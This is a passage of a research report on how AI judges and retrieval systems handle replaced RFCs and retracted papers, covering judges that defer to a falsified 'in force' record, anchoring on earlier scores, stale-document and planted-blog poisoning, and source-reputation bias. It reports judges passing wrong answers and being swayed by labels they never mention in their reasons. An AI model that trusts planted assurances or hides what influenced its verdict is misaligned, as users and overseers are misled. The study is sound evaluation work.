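The next line is about the cited document and is headed as a lookup in an amendment record. A complete record would list RFC 6312 as replaced, but for the main test the researchers deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, including this one, so the line gives the status of RFC 6312 as "in_force". The judge then passes or flags the answer. For each problem it finds, it picks a reason from a list, which includes that the cited document had been replaced, did not yet exist or does not address the question.

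Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge reported that the cited RFC had been replaced. This strict scoring mattered most for the correct answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had both texts but no record of replaced documents, it found fault with 22 of the 48 answers that cited the new RFC but never called the new RFC outdated. Looser scoring would have treated those complaints as confusion about dates, although they were about something else.

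A judge is worth paying for only if it does better than the baseline, an ordinary program that looks up the cited RFC in the same record. With a complete record, the program catches all 48 outdated citations and raises no false alarms. With half the replacements deleted, it catches the 24 whose replacements are still listed.

A pilot showed why questions dated before the replacement are useful. Working from the texts, an open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as the best commercial models. But it also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that cited the old RFC while it was still current. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to five. The four judges in the main test raised very few such false alarms.

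### What the record changed

With a complete record, Gemma 4 26B caught 47 of the 48 outdated citations, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48. The lookup program would have done the same at almost no cost. The record also reduced false alarms. Given only the texts, each judge wrongly flagged six to nine of the 48 RFCs that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the record, Claude flagged four and the others flagged none.

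The table shows how many of the 24 deleted replacements each judge caught, first from the texts alone and then with the damaged record presented in four ways. The lookup program caught none.

| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Headed "unverified note" | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
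| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

When the record listed the old document as "in force", every judge missed some replacements it had caught from the texts, and none caught a new one. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge passed the answer without reporting any problem. In two cases the replacement should have been hard to overlook, because the new document's title names the old one, as in "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic". Gemini caught both from the texts but missed both once the "in force" line was added.

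The researchers repeated the test with a second random choice of deletions. Again every judge lost catches and gained none. Across the 36 different replacements deleted in one round or the other, the share caught fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude. The direction is therefore fairly secure, but the ranking of the judges is not. In the pilot, with a different set of deletions, Claude had kept ten of the eleven catches it made from the texts. (An AI assistant from Claude's developer wrote the test software and analysed the replies, but the answer key came from the official index.)

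The judges had some reason to follow the record. The prompt presented the line as a lookup in an amendment record and didn't say that the record had gaps, and following the record made the judges more accurate when it was right. But a developer who adds a judge to catch what the record misses gains very little if the judge follows the record even where it is incomplete.

### Changing the wording, the heading and the instructions

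When the record described replaced documents such as RFC 6312 as "no replacement recorded", which is true, instead of "in force", which is false, judges caught only a few more replacements, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With 24 cases, a small benefit could easily go unnoticed. But the judges still caught far fewer replacements than they did from the texts alone, so an omission can cause most of the drop in detection without any false statement.

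Calling the record an unverified note from an automated tagger, or warning that it left out some replaced documents, worked much better for three of the four judges. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most or all of the catches they had lost, while Gemma recovered few. Claude had lost only eight, and its recovery was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The false alarms came back too. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of the merely updated RFCs from the texts alone, none with the "in force" line, ten with the "unverified" heading and eight with the warning. The record was right about all of these documents, so a judge that weighed it against the texts case by case should have kept most of the benefit. It looks more as if the judges stopped relying on the record and went back to relying on the texts. (A few of these false alarms are defensible. All four judges flagged RFC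 6810, which describes a protocol that has since had a new version, and some readers would prefer to be sent to that one.)

The judges may have detected the conflict but had no way to report it. After a reader suggested this, Shah and colleagues added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 deleted replacements, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Gemini could therefore report a conflict in many of the cases it had previously passed without reporting one. That would be useful in practice, because a program could send those answers to a person. The added option did not make Gemini any better at identifying the error, and its correct catches fell from one to zero.

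A developer could also withhold the record from the judge, run the lookup separately, and flag an answer if either the lookup or the judge finds a problem. Nobody tested this arrangement, but the published counts are enough to calculate how it would have performed. The lookup would catch the 24 replacements still in the record, and the judge would add any of the other 24 that it detects from the texts.

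| Judge | Caught with record and warning (of 48) | Caught with separate lookup (of 48) | Updated RFCs wrongly flagged, record and warning (of 48) | Updated RFCs wrongly flagged, separate lookup (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 47 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 47 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41 | 41 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29 | 37 | 1 | 6 |

The two arrangements perform about equally well for the three commercial models. For Gemma, the separate lookup catches more but also raises more false alarms. The lookup's main advantage is that it does not depend on how a particular model reacts to a warning. It also keeps matches in the record, which are close to proof if the record is good, separate from the judge's suspicions, which are weaker evidence.

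### False assurances, false alarms and earlier scores

"In force" is an assurance, and language models seem to check assurances less than they check accusations. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in computer code accompanied by notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. False notes that the code contained a safety check reduced the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it.

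If the same holds for retractions, wrongly marking a source "retracted" would do less harm than wrongly marking it "not retracted", at least where the judge can check. Code is a favourable case because the evidence against the note is in the text the judge is reading.

Liu and Gao also tried to fix the problem. Their most promising instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, failed when they repeated the test on new code. They had more success when they had the model check each note in a separate call and then showed it which notes had turned out to be false. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not significant.

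Judges also shift their grades toward earlier verdicts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades in this version, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points.

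The effect also appeared on a company's own data. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 marketing messages that an earlier program had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it could not see the old label and 11.3% when it could. Similarly, if a retraction database wrongly lists a paper as sound, a judge shown that listing may be half as likely to correct the error as a judge who isn't.

A warning had mixed results here as well. When told to disregard the earlier score, GPT-4.1 shifted its grade for a summary about as much as it did without the warning. But on 219 messages that the earlier program had classified correctly, a false label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points without the warning and, on average, not at all with it.

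These studies suggest that a warning helps when the judge has better evidence to rely on. The judges in the RFC test had two abstracts, and GPT-4.1 had the message it was classifying. When judges score a summary, the summary alone does not determine whether it deserves a 4 or a 5, so they had less to rely on once the warning discredited the earlier score. The same may be true of the search tests by Yang and colleagues, where labelling the results as unreliable made little difference and the models could use only their memories and more searches. This is a guess from a few experiments that differ in many other ways, but it matters for retracted papers because there is often little other evidence.

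### When judges ignore a wrong reference

In other experiments, judges overruled the reference answers they were given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade against it, but swapped the correct reference for a wrong one. For example, they might replace the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with Joyce John II, who has no connection with football. If the reference is Lehmann, a judge that follows its instructions should pass the answer "Lehmann" and fail "Buffon".

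On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Across the models, judges most often erred by rejecting answers that matched the new reference.

Lee and colleagues treat GPT-4o's departures from the reference as a failure, which they are for a judge that is supposed to grade against it. But if the reference comes from a fraudulent paper, those departures offer some protection, whereas GPT-5 follows the reference so consistently that it would pass nearly every answer that agreed with the fraud. GPT-4o's protection is limited, because it still followed its instructions in 77.1% of the science cases when the wrong reference was plausible, as a competent fraud would be.

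The models' own knowledge explains much of the pattern. When Lee and colleagues swapped in a reference that matched the judge's own knowledge, the drop in accuracy nearly disappeared. The drop was also small for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to have learned firmly. Step-by-step reasoning, often recommended for judges, made GPT-4o more likely to disregard a random reference on science questions.

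Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied judges that check the details an AI agent enters when it uses other software. In one case, an agent booking a hire car entered the correct vehicle number, which it had taken from a long list of search results. The judges saw only the first part of the list, which did not include that number, and all four rejected it. When another model that could read the whole list gave the judges the expected number and its source, all four accepted it.

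A model could not have learned that vehicle number from training, and in such cases the judges relied heavily on whatever value they could see. In a controlled version, the researchers put the correct value outside the text the judges could see and left wrong values visible. The judges then scored a correct value above a wrong one only 40% to 49% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with between 92% and nearly 100% when the correct entry was in view.

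Next, Ma and colleagues took written references that named the correct value and changed only that value. On two of the three sets of tasks, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and that of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points. The effect on wrong values was weaker on the third set, where the judges had rejected nearly all of them before the change. The judges were fairly small models, with at most 27 billion parameters where the size is public, so stronger judges may behave differently.

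Most retracted papers concern obscure facts, more like the vehicle number than the name of a famous goalkeeper, so a judge's memory will seldom help it resist a false reference. If the judge's training data included a famous false finding, its memory could even support the reference.

Even a correct reference can make a judge less precise. In tests on news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge the original article improved its precision (the share of its complaints that point to real errors). Adding a correct reference summary undid 82% of that improvement. Developers should probably limit what they add to a judge's prompt.

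### Retracted papers usually have no successor

Shah and colleagues' judges could compare each old document with its replacement, whereas a retracted paper normally has no similar document to compare it with. In 33 of the 48 pairs the two titles were nearly identical, and each judge caught between 29 and 33 of these from the texts alone. In the other 15 pairs, GPT-5.5 caught 13 replacements, Gemini 11, Claude seven and Gemma two. Every updated RFC that a judge wrongly flagged also had a near-identical title. The judges seem to infer a replacement largely from how similar the two documents are.

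Some journals replace the papers they retract if the underlying science is still valid. The medical journal *JAMA* also considers whether it would have published the paper with its new conclusion, according to *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals*. Papers with invented data do not qualify, so the worst papers are the least likely to have a replacement.

Even a promised replacement may be slow to appear. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* found nine Covid-19 papers, mostly preprints, whose retraction notices gave a planned update as the reason. None had a new version by 19 December 2020.

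Shah and colleagues' pilot provides the closest evidence on what happens without a successor. Some judges saw less of the evidence, and none had a record to consult. The score below covers 24 replacements and is the share of outdated citations caught minus the share of citations wrongly flagged when the old RFC was still current.

| Judge | Both texts | Old document's text only | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|
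| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | Not tested | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 25 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67 | Not tested | 12 |

Without the new document, the judges' scores fell by at least half. Gemini flagged all 24 outdated citations when it saw only the citation, but it gave the right reason for just 11. Some of these flags may have come from memory, or from a reasonable guess that a standard from the 1990s is out of date by 2026, but age is a much weaker clue that a source has been retracted.

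An incomplete retraction record therefore probably prevents fewer detections than an incomplete record of replaced RFCs, because a judge that reads an ordinary retracted paper rarely detects a problem anyway. Warning the judge that the record has gaps would probably also help less, since it would send the judge back to a text that may contain nothing wrong.

The danger remains for papers whose faults are visible, such as the second bixonimania preprint. A judge that read the preprint alone might have noticed the made-up participants. If it had also been given a line stating that no withdrawal was recorded, it might have passed the preprint without comment, as Gemini did with most of the replaced RFCs. Nobody has tested this, but a test would be easy to run on withdrawn papers that contain known errors.

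A test could also use real successors, since Retraction Watch marks some cases in its database as "Retract and Replace", a label it generally associates with significant errors. Such a test would mostly cover honest mistakes. Shah and colleagues deleted replacements at random, but real databases tend to be missing recent retractions, so the test should delete those in particular.

Even when the record contains the retraction, its wording matters. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied models that write answers from outdated documents. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official advice or rules had changed. In one case, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies. In one stress test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers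 that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

Instructing the model to follow the document roughly doubled the share of correct answers that an outdated document overturned, from 30% to 66% for a Llama model and from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model. Many RAG systems include a similar instruction to keep their answers grounded.

The researchers then took 50 of the changes and showed models the same old document, dating the question either before or after the change. The dates alone made little difference to the answers. But once the researchers also stated in the prompt when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less. If judges behave the same way, a developer should state explicitly that a paper no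 longer counts as evidence, rather than leave the judge to infer this from the publication and retraction dates.

That statement needs more care for a retraction than for a change of advice. An old RFC was the right document to cite until the new one replaced it, so Shah and colleagues were right to count the earlier answers as correct. Invented data, however, were false from the start. Suppose someone asks what the evidence on a blood-pressure drug showed in 2018, and the answer relies on a fraudulent trial that its journal retracted in 2026. A judge that compares the two dates would find nothing wrong, because the trial had not yet been retracted in 2018. That verdict would help a historian who wants to know what doctors believed at the time, but not someone who wants to know whether the drug worked. To tell these cases apart, the judge would need the reason for the retraction as well as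 its date.

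## Source reputation as evidence

When a record has no entry for a paper, a judge can still consider who published it, who wrote it and which papers it cites. This evidence can't show that a particular finding is false, but it can change the probability that it is, as a flag from a text-screening tool does.

Suppose that one paper in a hundred is bad, and that bad papers are five times as likely as sound ones to come from a certain publisher. The odds that a paper from this publisher is bad are 5 to 99, or about 5%. If its author also has earlier retractions, and bad papers are four times as likely as sound ones to have such an author, the odds rise to 20 to 99, or about 17%. Combining the two clues this way is valid only if they are independent. If the author's earlier retractions all came from one batch issued by the same publisher, the judge would be counting much the same evidence twice.

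A source's reputation is easy to look up and is available before any retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi found that biomedical papers retracted after January 2024 had been published for a median of about 2.7 years before retraction.

Source reputation can also help when no other source contradicts a false claim. In an example from *AuthRank* (2025), a study of poisoned security reports, an attacker registers a web domain for a future malware campaign and plants a blog post calling it harmless. No genuine document mentions the domain. That one post misled the system when it ran without credibility scores, but with the scores added, the system reported that there was little authoritative information about the domain. The same answer would have been right for bixonimania in May 2024, when the only sources were blog posts and two preprints.

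Using a source's reputation as evidence faces serious objections. Good journals publish bad papers, and *The Lancet* published both Wakefield's vaccine paper and the codeine report. Honest authors without a track record may look suspicious, and anyone can copy a respected name.

### Which sources models believe

Language models favour some kinds of source without being told to. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person, and had each model choose between the two answers. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or named individual.

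Their measure of source preference is the change in the probability of an answer when the labels appear:

Source preference = *P*(A | tables with sources) − *P*(A | tables without sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 without labels, and 0.75 when A is labelled as coming from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the government source is 20 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

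All 13 models preferred a table with any source to one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both of the last two groups. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

The correct response was that nobody could tell, since both facts were invented and equally plausible. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still chose one of the two facts most of the time.

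Repetition could reverse these preferences. The researchers set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference (percentage points) | Which source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
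| One table credited to two users | 6.2 | Government |

A claim gains some support when a second user agrees with it, but none when the same user repeats it. The models responded almost as strongly to a second copy from the same user as to one from a second user, and hardly at all to a second user without a second copy. This is worrying for RAG systems, which may retrieve several passages from one paper, or several reviews that repeat one retracted trial.

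An instruction to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. They also told the trained model to consider credibility. When an unattributed claim competed with a government source, the training and instruction together cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training examples included only newspapers and individuals, so the remedy carried over to other kinds of source.

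But they tried this on only one model, and in their simple set-up a program could have deleted the duplicate tables instead. Real documents repeat a claim in different words, which makes duplicates harder to remove. The experiment also used invented sources and had the models choose immediately, without step-by-step reasoning, and all 13 models are old by the standards of late 2026. It measures what models prefer, but not whether following that preference would make their answers more accurate.

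### Real sources and newer models

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found that real source names affect newer models' choices too. They had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers, and compared results that met the same requirements but came from different websites. In the scholarly searches, models were 9 to 21 percentage points more likely to choose the same text when it appeared with a favoured website's address instead of a disfavoured one.

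The preference could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer and the model chose only one of the two. The worse item won 68% of the time if it came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site. With the sites the other way round, it won 2% of the time. (These are medians across models and kinds of search.)

Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can form. They trained three small models to choose between products from invented shops, and one shop's name appeared with the better product in 80% of the examples. Afterwards the models still relied on the name when the two products were equally good, choosing that shop 70% to 75% of the time.

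Models take some account of a source's expertise. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) attached different journal names to near-identical papers and asked models to choose between them. Models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. They also consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of recent citations. Other credentials had less consistent effects. Models often treated "K years old" and "established in year Y" differently, although they give the same information.

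All these experiments used conflicting sources. A reputation label does much less when every document contains the same false claim. Yang and colleagues found that labelling their altered search results as unreliable helped only slightly, and naming a source had a similarly small effect. Models adopted the false answer 75.4% of the time with no label, 72.4% when the label was Wikipedia and 71.1% when it was X, the social network. So a judge that finds only a retracted trial on a question may accept it even if the trial has a poor reliability rating.

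### Citing retracted work as a warning sign

Citation links can give a paper a reputation that does not depend on a famous name. A paper that cites retracted work may come from the same paper mill or rest on the same bad data. Earlier studies found that such papers were retracted more often, but these studies were retrospective, and the correlation could have arisen simply because some journals retracted many papers together.

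Mohasel Arjomandi tested the signal as a screening tool would use it. He used the citations and retractions known on 31 January 2024 to score 10.5 million biomedical papers then in good standing, and checked which of them journals had retracted by 30 October 2026. Journals had retracted 4,323, or 0.041%. He fixed the main analysis before looking at the outcomes, but added the separate figures for non-review papers afterwards.

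| Retracted papers cited | Later retracted, all papers | Later retracted, without reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035% | 0.036% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 3 or 4 | 0.83% | 1.52% |
| 5 or more | 0.76% | 2.27% |

The middle column stops rising because of review articles. They make up 70% of the papers that cite five or more retracted works, and journals almost never retract them.

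Overall, papers that cited retracted work were 8.8 times as likely to be retracted later. Compared only with papers from the same journal and year, their odds of retraction were about three times as high (odds ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 2.73 to 3.27). Much of the original difference therefore came from the journals. To avoid double-counting, a judge that has already allowed for the journal should multiply the odds by about three, not nine. The length of the reference list did not explain the remaining difference.

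Only nine of the 1,000 papers that cited the most retracted work were later retracted (0.9%). Leaving out reviews raised this to 22 (2.2%).

A strong association can produce such a weak screen because retraction is so rare. Before anyone looks at the references, the odds that one of these papers will be retracted are about 1 to 2,427. Some 15.8% of the papers retracted later had cited retracted work, compared with 2.08% of the others:

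Likelihood ratio = 15.8% ÷ 2.08% ≈ 7.6

Multiplying the odds by 7.6 gives about 1 to 319. Flagging every paper that cites retracted work would mean 218,561 flags to find 683 later retractions. A clue would need a likelihood ratio of about 2,400 to make retraction as likely as not.

The screen also misses most cases. Of the 4,323 papers later retracted, 3,640 (84%) had cited no retracted work. A clean reference list is therefore weak reassurance, reducing the odds of retraction by only about 14%.

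A journal's retraction record was even less reliable. Mohasel Arjomandi also ranked papers by the share of their journal's articles that had already been retracted. When the ranking started from September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, 68 of the top 1,000 papers were later retracted, but when it started from January 2024, only one was. A journal's retraction rate is a good guide while a publisher is retracting bad papers in bulk, but a judge that keeps using it afterward will suspect the wrong papers.

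These figures probably understate how many of the flagged papers are bad. The follow-up lasted less than three years, and some bad papers are never retracted.

### The Feet of Clay Detector

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, has built the Feet of Clay Detector, a public tool that uses this signal. It is part of the Problematic Paper Screener (2021), a website that combines data from Crossref, PubMed and other services to find suspect papers. The detector lists articles that cite retracted, withdrawn or removed work. It also lists articles that cite papers that have expressions of concern or that the website's other detectors have flagged.

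The results need human checking. Problematic Paper Screener's *'Feet of Clay' Detector* page says the listed articles "may be unreliable" and asks readers to post confirmed problems on PubPeer. According to Mohasel Arjomandi, Cabanac himself has posted comments on more than 1,700 articles.

The list of articles that cite retracted work is too long for anyone to read in full. The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* reported an earlier count of more than 764,000, about 5,000 of them with at least five retracted references. The total later passed 1.1 million, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Retract papers based on flawed citations,’ urges integrity tsar*. Cabanac complained there that he knew of no publisher with a team to check the bibliographies of what it sells.

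The worst cases are easier to interpret. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reported that one article at the top of Cabanac's list had 51 references, 33 of them retracted, and that its author, Ali Nazari, had written 32 of the retracted papers himself. A review that cited 33 retracted trials by strangers would be weaker evidence of misconduct by its author.

A review that cites retracted studies might be unreliable even if its authors are honest. Times Higher Education describes a book chapter on lung cancer that its publisher retracted two months after publication because it cited 64 studies that had been retracted or had expressions of concern. The references mattered because the chapter's statements rested on them, not as a clue to its authors' honesty.

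This second use of the detector is probably better for a judge. Mohasel Arjomandi's test counts a flagged review as a false alarm unless a journal retracts it, even if one of its conclusions rests on a retracted trial. A judge could use the list to find the retracted reference and then apply the removal test, without guessing whether a journal will retract the review.

### Retrieval weighted by reliability

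Instead of leaving reputation to the judge, a developer can build it into the document search. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

Score = similarity × reliability weight

The weights were chosen by hand and range from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers to 0.30 for AI-generated text. A social media post (weight 0.40) with a similarity of 0.80 would score 0.32, below a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.60, which would score 0.57.

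The test used ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which were deliberately misleading, and retrieved five documents per question. With the weights, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%. The weights contain no information about a document's topic, so the gain probably reflects which kinds of source happened to be relevant in this small collection. The number of misleading documents among the 50 retrieved fell only from 16 to 14, and it rose for two of the questions.

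The misleading documents were also accurately labeled as AI-generated or user-generated text. They were harder to keep out when the researchers gave them more respectable labels. A retracted trial would get the full 0.95 without a false label, because a journal did peer-review it. *M-Eval* (2025), a system for checking medical answers, has a similar weakness because it rates articles by their journal and publication date.

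Another approach estimates reliability from how often sources agree. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, start by giving every source an equal vote on a set of test questions. They then calculate how often each source matches the winning answers, adjust its vote accordingly, and repeat until the votes settle. With *N* sources, a source that matches a share *w* of the winning answers gets this weight:

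*v* = *Nw* − 1

In one example, six sources were queried for the return date of a television series. Two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no answer. A simple majority vote would choose 2018, which is wrong. Weighting the answers by each source's estimated reliability selects the correct date, November 2017. The two sources that gave 2018 had reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which translated to weights of 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 combined. The source that gave 2017 had a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34.

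Hwang and colleagues' method was consistently more accurate than simple voting and standard RAG on simulated sources of mixed quality. But because it starts from a majority vote, it could favour a cluster of paper-mill articles over the one honest study among them. The team warns that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to check against.

Asking a model to rate the trustworthiness of retrieved documents seems to add little. In a small trial reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model did this and then rewrote its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

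None of these trials used retracted papers. They offer some evidence that reputation helps when unreliable sources are easy to recognise, but retracted papers often are not.

### Who loses marks

Reliability scores can penalise sources for being new or obscure. Hwang and colleagues estimated the reliability of an account on X that posts breaking news at 0.660, compared with 0.738 from fact-checking. They attribute the less accurate results for this account to a lack of other sources to confirm recent news. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave documents of unknown origin a weight of 0.35, below the 0.40 for social media posts, so a sound report with no source label would rank below an equally relevant social media post.

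Authors at less famous universities face a similar penalty. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini, an older model, act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from a leading journal. They attached invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. The same papers received lower quality scores in every field when attributed to the less prestigious universities. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly disappeared after correction for the number of tests.

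Howell and colleagues assigned the universities at random, so the lower scores could not reflect a difference in quality. In ordinary submissions an author's university might be informative, but a judge that can read the whole paper should need that information much less. An author's own record is more relevant but can also mislead, as when chatbots wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's sound papers.

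Khan and colleagues found that models usually give a news outlet's web address or social media handle much the same preference as its name when it resembles the name. They warn that impostors could exploit this. Genuine sources can also lose out. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its name, but in only 53% under its handle, @apfactcheck.

Labels affect judges even when the judges can check the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected the same database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false warning from a supposed expert, and it failed the transfer with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. A judge's explanation may not reveal this influence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled as written by humans or experts but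 did not mention authorship in their reasons.

A label saying who wrote an answer may affect the answer's score more than it affects whether a judge detects a definite error. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them instead of to another assistant. But when asked to correct wrong answers, they corrected all of them under both labels, though the errors may have been easy.

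Khan and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore the source was largely ineffective. Hiding the source is more promising. Song and colleagues graded the search results in their study with a judge that saw the text without web addresses or source names. It agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. A developer could have a judge assess the content this way first, then have a separate program adjust the assessment for the source's record.

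## Retraction records and other provenance metadata

A program can adjust a judge's assessment to account for a source's record only if it can find that record. A retraction starts as a notice written for people and passes through several organisations before software can use it.

### From a journal notice to a database entry

After a journal publishes a retraction notice, its publisher is supposed to report it to Crossref, the non-profit that registers DOIs (permanent article identifiers) for most scholarly publishers. Publishers have often skipped this step. Crossref dropped its fee for registering retractions in 2020, but LSE's *Making retraction data freely accessible* (2023) reported that Crossref's records still included only about 14,000 retractions, when the Retraction Watch database held 43,000.

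Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in September 2023 and made it public. According to Crossref's documentation page, *Retraction Watch*, Retraction Watch finds notices by searching scholarly databases, publishers' websites and the wider web, and through reports from the community. It updates the data every working day. Since January 2025, programs have been able to query these entries together with publishers' own reports. Each entry shows whether it came from Retraction Watch or a publisher, and the same retraction can appear twice.

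A program can easily misread this data. When Crossref announced the change, it printed a sample record for what appears to be a retraction notice. The publisher's entry gives the DOI of another document, presumably the retracted article, but the Retraction Watch entry gives the DOI of the notice itself. This may be a mistake in the example, but a program that relied on the Retraction Watch entry would mark the notice as retracted and miss the article. Real indexes contain similar errors. In *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources*, Schneider and colleagues (2023) checked 201 entries by hand and found that 59 were retraction notices rather than retracted papers.

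In June 2024 the National Information Standards Organization, a US standards body for publishers and libraries, issued a recommended practice for communicating retractions. NISO (2024) asks publishers to put "RETRACTED:" before the title, with the colon to distinguish the label from a title that happens to begin with the word "Retracted". It also asks them to watermark the PDF, link the notice and the article to each other, make the notice free to read, and send a machine-readable alert to the databases that received the original.

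NISO recommends a header throughout a retracted paper with the words "RETRACTED ON" and the date. This recommendation could be especially useful for AI systems, because a passage from the middle of the paper might then include the warning if the software extracting the text keeps page headers.

NISO's recommended practice lists 23 pieces of metadata for a retracted paper, eight of them essential. According to slides from CHORUS (2024), a publishing non-profit, the eight include the marked title, the publication date and a link between the notice and the paper. The reason for the retraction is recommended but not essential. NISO notes that publishers sometimes need an institution's consent before they can mention misconduct. It also warns that people and machines may take a missing tag to mean that there is no such concern.

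### What publishers do

Publishers can ignore a recommended practice, and their record before this one was mixed. In Retraction Watch's *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’* (2024), a researcher who had studied retraction notices said that some failed to meet even standards that look easy, such as being free to read and labeled as retractions.

Oppenlaender's study of ten publishers covers some of the same points as NISO's advice, though it did not test whether the publishers follow that advice. Only 2.4% of retractions were behind a paywall. The share was highest at IEEE, the engineering society, at 5.8%, and zero at Hindawi, PLoS and ACM.

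IEEE's retraction notices were much less informative. Retraction Watch tags 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions (94%) as having notices with little or no information. A judge that looked up one of these papers would find the retraction, but probably not the reason for it.

IEEE was also the fastest, with a median of 41 days between publication and retraction, compared with 558 days at Elsevier and 1,568 days (more than four years) at PLoS. These figures are a poor guide to which publisher is most careful, because they include only papers that were eventually retracted. A publisher that investigated ten-year-old papers would look slower than one that never reopened old cases.

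Publishers also reverse some retractions. Oppenlaender counted 98 reinstated papers, 86 of them at Elsevier. A paper in the database may therefore no longer be retracted, so a program has to read the type and date of its latest entry.

### How complete the records are

Sebo and Sebo (2025), in *Comparing the performance of Retraction Watch Database, PubMed, and Web of Science*, searched three databases for retracted papers from 131 leading medical journals. Together the databases listed 878 retracted papers. The table compares their results with those of two other checks, by Mohasel Arjomandi and Gracia, which started from papers in the Retraction Watch database.

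| Database | Retracted papers checked | Share marked as retracted | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch | 878 in leading medical journals | 92.8% | Sebo and Sebo |
| PubMed | The same 878 | 86.3% | Sebo and Sebo |
| Web of Science | The same 878 | 83.6% | Sebo and Sebo |
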